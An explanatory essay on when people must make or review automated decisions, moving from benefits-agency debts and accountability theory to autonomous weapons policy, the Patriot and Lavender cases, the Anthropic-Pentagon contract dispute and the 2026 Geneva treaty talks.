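In 2020 the legal scholar Aziz Huq rejected a general right to a human decision, because people also make mistakes and their reasoning can be as hard to inspect as a machine's. He proposed instead an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, one that also meets standards of due process, privacy and equal treatment.

The benefits agency example shows why this is appealing. The agency's software has an error rate of 3%, and its caseworkers have an error rate of 6%. If 1,000 claimants had to choose between them before knowing whose case would go wrong, they would have good reason to choose the software, because 30 fewer of them would receive a wrongful decision. A right to a human decision would protect their dignity, but the extra errors would leave some of them with unpaid rent.

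But Huq's right is harder for an individual to use. The warehouse worker can tell whether somebody listened to her, but she would need a regulator or a court to test the software on thousands of cases to find out whether it is well calibrated. Good overall results also wouldn't explain why it charged her. The two rights can be combined by requiring the agency to use the more accurate method for the first decision and to have a person hear anybody who objects to it.

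### Who has the last word

People may also work harder at a decision if it is theirs to make. In a 2020 paper, the economists Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans modelled an organisation that can give final authority to either a person or an AI. The AI's choices may be closer to what the organisation wants. But the person can make an effort to learn more about the options, and has less reason to do so if the AI may overrule them.

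Suppose a caseworker can check a doubtful debt by ringing the employer. They would need to gain at least £4 to justify the effort, and they value correcting a wrongful debt at £50, out of pride in their work. If 10% of these debts are wrong, a call is worth £5 to them on average, so they make it. Now suppose a supervisor restores the software's figure in half the cases the caseworker corrects. A call is then worth only £2.50, so the caseworker stops ringing. Over 100 doubtful debts, the number of corrections falls from ten to zero, rather than to the five that would remain if the caseworker kept ringing.

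More accurate software can have the same effect. If only 5% of the debts were wrong, a call would again be worth £2.50, even with full authority. Athey and colleagues show that an organisation that needs people's effort may therefore do better with a less reliable AI. Similarly, recruiters read CVs more carefully when they had a deliberately imperfect AI.

This is a mathematical argument, and it assumes that effort produces useful knowledge. Bail judges have the last word, yet most of them made worse decisions than the algorithm when they overruled it. A person with authority may also use it to pursue their own goals instead of the organisation's. The model is a reason to avoid having reviewers whose decisions can easily be ignored, but it does not show that reviewers with real power will decide well.

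### What a gate needs to make someone accountable

Bovens's definition can serve as a test of an approval gate. Each part of the relationship between actor and forum sets a requirement for the gate, and a gate can meet some of these requirements and fail others.

| Part of the relationship | What the gate needs | How it could fail at the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| The decision is the actor's own | Authority to refuse | The caseworker can only approve a debt or return it for recalculation |
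| The actor can explain it | Enough information and time | The caseworker sees only the final figure and has 72 seconds |
| The forum can question it | A record of the reasons | The file contains an approval code and nothing else |
| The actor may face consequences | Liability that matches control | The agency disciplines the caseworker for a flaw in the software |

Reviewers should write down their reasons when they make the decision, because they may later invent better ones. They should also record what they looked at apart from the software's answer. "The payslips show that the May payment covers March to May" is stronger evidence of a check than "the calculation appears correct", which somebody could write without checking anything. If writing this record takes three minutes for each of 1,000 recoveries, it adds 50 hours to the roughly 83 that the reviews already take.

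Liability can distort decisions if it falls on only one kind of mistake. If the agency disciplines caseworkers for cancelling a genuine debt but never for approving a false one, their safest course is to approve everything. Blocking everything becomes safest if they are disciplined for every false debt they approve, including those that nothing in the file could have revealed. A fairer rule would hold caseworkers responsible for what they could have found out with the time and documents they had, and the agency's leaders responsible for the time and documents they provided.

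The same rule would have made Vasquez answer for watching her phone, and Uber's managers for having one driver, unwatched cameras and delayed braking. Bovens regards individual accountability, in proportion to what each person did, as the fairest approach. It is also slow, because somebody has to establish who did what, so it depends on records of both design decisions and reviews.

An organisation may meet these conditions when it introduces a gate and stop meeting them later. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports that people in earlier experiments grew more reliant on tools that gave them direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors. Spatola recommends testing whether officials can still detect the software's failures after long use. If they can't, their names on the decisions are weak evidence that they made them.

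Green argues that ineffective human oversight lets an agency's leaders take credit for the software when it works and blame their staff when it doesn't. Austria's public employment service, for example, praised the objectivity of an algorithm for assessing job seekers, but called the algorithm a mere "second opinion" when critics pointed out its limits.

### Ways to answer without reviewing every case

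Accountability, as Bovens defines it, requires an actor to explain what they did after the fact. The accountability argument therefore does not by itself require an organisation to hold each decision until a person approves it. Someone can also be accountable for the system as a whole.

The simplest way is to make the organisation liable. A court can then order it to pay without working out which employee was at fault, which avoids the problem of many hands. Liability can also avoid the responsibility gap, since the law can make a company pay for harm that nobody in it could have predicted. It also gives the organisation a reason to fix the design, which a reviewer usually has no power to do.

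The strength of that reason depends on how many victims make a claim. The benefits agency's software wrongly charges 30 people in every 1,000, at a cost of £2,000 each. If the agency had to compensate all of them, it would owe £60,000, so a £20,000 repair would save money. If only 12% of them claim, it owes about £7,200, and ignoring the fault is cheaper. A settlement can also end a case without anyone explaining what happened. Public bodies are harder to punish than companies because taxpayers pay their fines. Bovens also noted in 2007 that most European countries exempted at least their central government from criminal liability.

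Auditors can find errors that nobody complains about. An auditor who checks a random sample of debts could discover the problem with lump-sum wages even if every affected claimant had paid without protest. An audit can also examine decisions made long before a case arises, as the NTSB's investigation did with Uber's decisions. But auditors usually have to rely on others to act on their findings. The NTSB is not allowed to assign blame, and the law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. In its report, 20 months after the crash, it found that Arizona still had no safety approval process for self-driving tests. An audit also doesn't give the warehouse worker anyone to talk to.

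Green proposes holding leaders accountable before they use the software. A government agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision and show that it is accurate and fair. If the agency planned to rely on human reviewers, it would need evidence that they can do the job from experiments, first with members of the public and then with its own staff. Green would presume that human oversight does not work until the agency proves otherwise. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments may not use until the council has discussed a public report on it and voted.

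Review before a system is adopted has an advantage over every form of later review because it can reject the system entirely. A perfect reviewer would correct mistaken facial recognition matches but could not decide whether the police should scan faces at all. Green adds that better reviewers might even make that question harder to raise, because the system would look safer.

Approval in advance is least likely to catch problems that nobody anticipated. A council might ask the benefits agency for its error rate and never ask what happens when an employer reports three months' wages at once. The agency also writes the report that the council reads, and it may change the software a month after the vote. Green's proposal covers only governments, so it would not have applied to Uber. The NTSB recommended something similar for companies, however, when it urged Arizona to have experts review their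 safety plans before permitting tests.

None of these alternatives helps much when the harm cannot be undone afterwards. Compensation does not give back a month in jail or undo the removal of a child from its parents. Where a decision does that kind of harm, and especially where it depends on a judgment that no rule settles, there is a good case for requiring an official to make the decision beforehand and give reasons. The warehouse worker's debt is less serious if the agency deducts nothing until she has had a chance to object. The agency could let the software calculate debts under publicly approved rules, compensate people for the software's mistakes, and have a caseworker hear anyone who disputes the figure. But if she did owe the £1,200 and could not pay it without losing her home, a caseworker would have to decide whether to collect it.

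## Weapons: human decisions required whatever the machine can do

Someone who has been killed cannot ask for a review, so an army cannot let accurate software decide first and have a person hear objections later, as the benefits agency can. If a weapon made fewer mistakes than the soldiers it replaced, more people would die if a soldier had to make the decision. The use of force is therefore the hardest test of the claim that a person must decide even when the machine is more accurate.

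### Approving, supervising and setting limits

Suppose an army sends an armed drone to destroy tanks. An operator could examine each tank the drone finds and approve or refuse the attack. The drone could instead attack by itself while an operator watches, ready to call off the attack. Or a commander could restrict the drone beforehand to one model of tank, in a square five kilometres across, for 30 minutes, and then let it operate unsupervised.

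| Form of control | Term in US policy | If nobody acts after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each target | Semi-autonomous weapon | The drone does not attack |
| Supervising a weapon that can be stopped | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | The drone attacks |
| Setting limits in advance | Autonomous weapon | The drone attacks within the limits |

Requiring a person to approve each target is the only one of these controls that places a re-entry constraint on the attack itself. Supervision is an optional override, which helps only if the operator notices a mistake in time. Limits depend on what the commander knew at launch. A bus travelling at 60 km/h can cross the drone's square in five minutes, so a commander who checked the area beforehand knows little about who will be there 20 minutes later. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent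 the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users of such weapons will probably not know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023). It requires designers to make sure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to a weapon's use of force. The Arms Control Association and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic both criticise the directive for not defining "appropriate". The original 2012 version did not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", a phrase that never appeared in the department's policy, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an article from the think tank CSIS. A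 commander who sets sensible limits and launches a drone may therefore have exercised enough judgment.

One rule in the directive does work like a re-entry constraint. A weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator before continuing. A drone therefore needs a person's input to continue past those limits, but not to attack each tank within them.

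The strictest requirement for human decisions applies to the weapon as a whole. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before the military can use them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. Before approving use, the officials must confirm that the weapon has performed well under realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to defeat it, and that operators can understand it and switch it off. They also check that engineers can reprogram it quickly and that lawyers have reviewed it. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new review.

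Weapons that attack only targets chosen by an operator do not need this review. Neither do supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target equipment. In "cases of urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review.

The department does not appear to have replaced the directive in 2026. In July, Tan was still calling for an update to its definitions (*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, 2026). The department itself has changed faster. In June, President Trump ordered the military to speed up its adoption of AI (Weaver, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026), and a memo two months later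 set deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). If these efforts produce many more weapons for the same few officials to review, those officials could face the same queues as other reviewers, and the waiver would become more tempting.

### Someone to answer for a death

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument from responsibility in a 2007 article, "Killer Robots". He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who are trying to surrender. Sparrow holds that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for such deaths, and he argues that nobody can be in this case. Blaming the programmers would be unfair if they had warned the army that the weapon could choose badly. The commander did not choose the target, and the more freely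 the weapon chooses, the less fair it is to blame the commander. Punishing the machine would be meaningless. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong. His argument applies the responsibility gap to killing, and its conclusion would stand even if the weapon rarely made mistakes.

Sparrow's argument depends on whether the commander can fairly be held responsible for the attack. Gunners do not know exactly where each shell will land, but a court can still judge whether firing at a particular place was reckless. A commander has comparable control when sending a well-tested weapon into a small area for half an hour, but not when releasing it over a city for a week. The argument therefore supports tight limits on time and area more clearly than it supports requiring a human to approve every target.

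Another argument appeals to the dignity of the person killed. Christof Heyns, a UN expert on unlawful killings, argued that machines should not have the power of life and death over people. A machine kills somebody because sensor data match a pattern, and no one considers whether that person should die or could be spared. In August 2026, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC similarly called machines' autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line", as reported in The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026).

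Critics reply that a soldier killed by a shell from 20 kilometres away gets no individual consideration either. The dignity argument is also harder to defend if machines are more careful than soldiers. If attacks approved by soldiers would kill 60 civilians in a campaign and attacks chosen by a machine would kill 30, anyone who insists on human approval must justify the 30 extra deaths, even though those civilians might well have preferred to let a machine decide if that meant they would live.

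### The case for letting the machine decide

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could eventually behave better in war than people do. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has identified its target, and it does not act from fear or revenge. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect.

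Those figures show that the human standard is lower than one might hope, but they don't measure how well a machine would do. A machine would have to recognise a civilian holding a tool, or a wounded soldier who can no longer fight, while an enemy tried to deceive it. A software flaw could also cause the same mistake in thousands of weapons. Arkin's claim is a reason to test such machines, but it is still a prediction.

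The argument from speed is stronger. Suppose a missile flying at 300 metres a second appears over the horizon 25 kilometres from a ship. The crew has about 83 seconds before it hits. If 20 missiles arrive together, an operator who must approve each interception has about four seconds for each, and less in practice because the interceptors need part of the 83 seconds to reach their targets. The operator would either approve interceptions without time to assess them or approve them too late.

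Sparrow's and Heyns's arguments also hardly apply here, because destroying a missile kills nobody. This makes the directive's exemption for defensive systems reasonable, as long as the target really is a missile.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. A British military inquiry found that the Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile, using criteria that were too broad, and that the Tornado's identification signal had not worked. The battery also lacked communications links that could have given its crew more information about the surrounding airspace. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defence. Although they made the decision, nearly all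 they knew about the target came from the system that had misidentified it.

Ten days later a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the first version of Directive 3000.09, recounts in a 2018 book that the system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, apparently without expecting them to fire. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

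The Defense Science Board, which advises the Defense Department, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles. If the system mistook one flight in 4,000 for a missile, false alarms would slightly outnumber real ones. The board recommended giving operators more control and better software, displays and training. Crews needed a way to recognize false alarms, which a rule requiring their approval could not provide.

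### Twenty seconds for each target in Gaza

The Patriot crews had little time because they thought a missile was coming. An army choosing people to attack from intelligence records usually has more time, but it may not use it. In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war in Gaza. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was male. The army reportedly relied on the system after a sample suggested that it was right about 90% of the time.

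The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether a person is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and the military's own rules.

If the officers' account is accurate, around 3,700 of the 37,000 people could have been wrongly marked. Checking the target's sex would catch the wrongly marked women but none of the wrongly marked men. Records of how often analysts rejected a name and which other sources they consulted would help show which account is more accurate.

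In both accounts, a person approves the target. Under the American definitions, weapons used this way would not be autonomous, so a ban on autonomous weapons might not cover the practice. But approval given in a few seconds cannot satisfy Sparrow or Heyns, because the officer learns too little to be held responsible for the death and hardly considers the person targeted.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

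In February 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, entered a contract dispute over who sets such limits. Anthropic had been the first major AI company to agree to work on classified US military networks. The department wanted permission to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said its contracts had never included those two uses, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

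Anthropic said that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that current models were not reliable enough to power them. It had offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable, but the department had not accepted. Amodei later said the department would agree to trials in a controlled setting only if it could do whatever it wanted from the start. He added, "We are not categorically against fully autonomous weapons" (Deseret News, 2026).

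The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", as paraphrased in ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. But the department would end the partnership and label Anthropic a supply chain risk if the company did not accept "all lawful purposes" by a Friday deadline. Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, an under secretary, accused Amodei of wanting "to personally control the U.S military". By early March Anthropic had lost the contract.

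The two sides were closer on weapons than their language suggests. Neither said it wanted to use current models in weapons with no human involvement, and neither ruled out autonomous weapons permanently. Anthropic objected that current models were not capable enough, so better models could remove the objection. The two sides disagreed over whether a supplier may write the limit into a contract or must trust the government to follow the law. The department has a fair point that elected governments, rather than companies, should decide how an army fights. But "lawful" is a weak limit, because the department's own directive does not require anyone to approve each target, and the department can rewrite that directive. Amodei thought Congress should settle the matter.

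### The talks in Geneva

An international treaty would be harder to rewrite. States have discussed one for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Its review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) reports that an expert group will instead "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide afterwards whether it will be binding.

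Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. A wider coalition of 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, had called in October for a strict negotiating mandate, according to *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of reporting by The Guardian. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Israel opposed a timetable for a binding instrument, and Britain did not back the coalition's call. China has said it supports a ban, but in 2022 it defined unacceptable weapons so narrowly that most weapons under development might fall outside the definition. One of its criteria was that nobody could stop the weapon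 once it was launched.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the final text changed on the last night. A plan to negotiate a protocol became one to negotiate "an instrument", including prohibitions and restrictions. Russia still objected, and by 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the UN's disarmament chief also conceded that the result was "glass half full or half empty", while calling it a significant achievement (*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, ABC News, 2026).

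Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as states did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. That would remove the need for Russia's consent, but the countries building the most advanced weapons could refuse to join, as the United States, Russia and China did with both of those treaties.

Since 2021, the ICRC has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it would restrict the targets, area and duration of use, and require human supervision, but a human would not have to approve every target. Separate rules fit the arguments better than a single rule would, because dignity matters most when the target is a person, and a ship under missile attack has to respond quickly.

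### Nuclear weapons

The great powers have found it easier to agree about nuclear weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them. The statement is not a treaty, and it gives neither country a way to check the other's systems.

The case for a human decision is unusually strong here. A mistaken launch could kill millions of people, and nobody could reverse it. No country has enough experience to show that a machine would make that mistake rarely enough. The need for speed is also a weaker objection than in missile defence, because a country whose submarines can survive a first strike can retaliate without launching within minutes.

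The statement covers the decision to use the weapons, but a leader's decision depends on the warnings he or she receives. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles and because ground radar did not confirm the launch. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missiles. If software combined the satellite and radar data into a single warning with 99% confidence, a president with ten minutes to respond would still make the decision, but would not see the disagreement between satellite and radar that helped Petrov recognize the false alarm.
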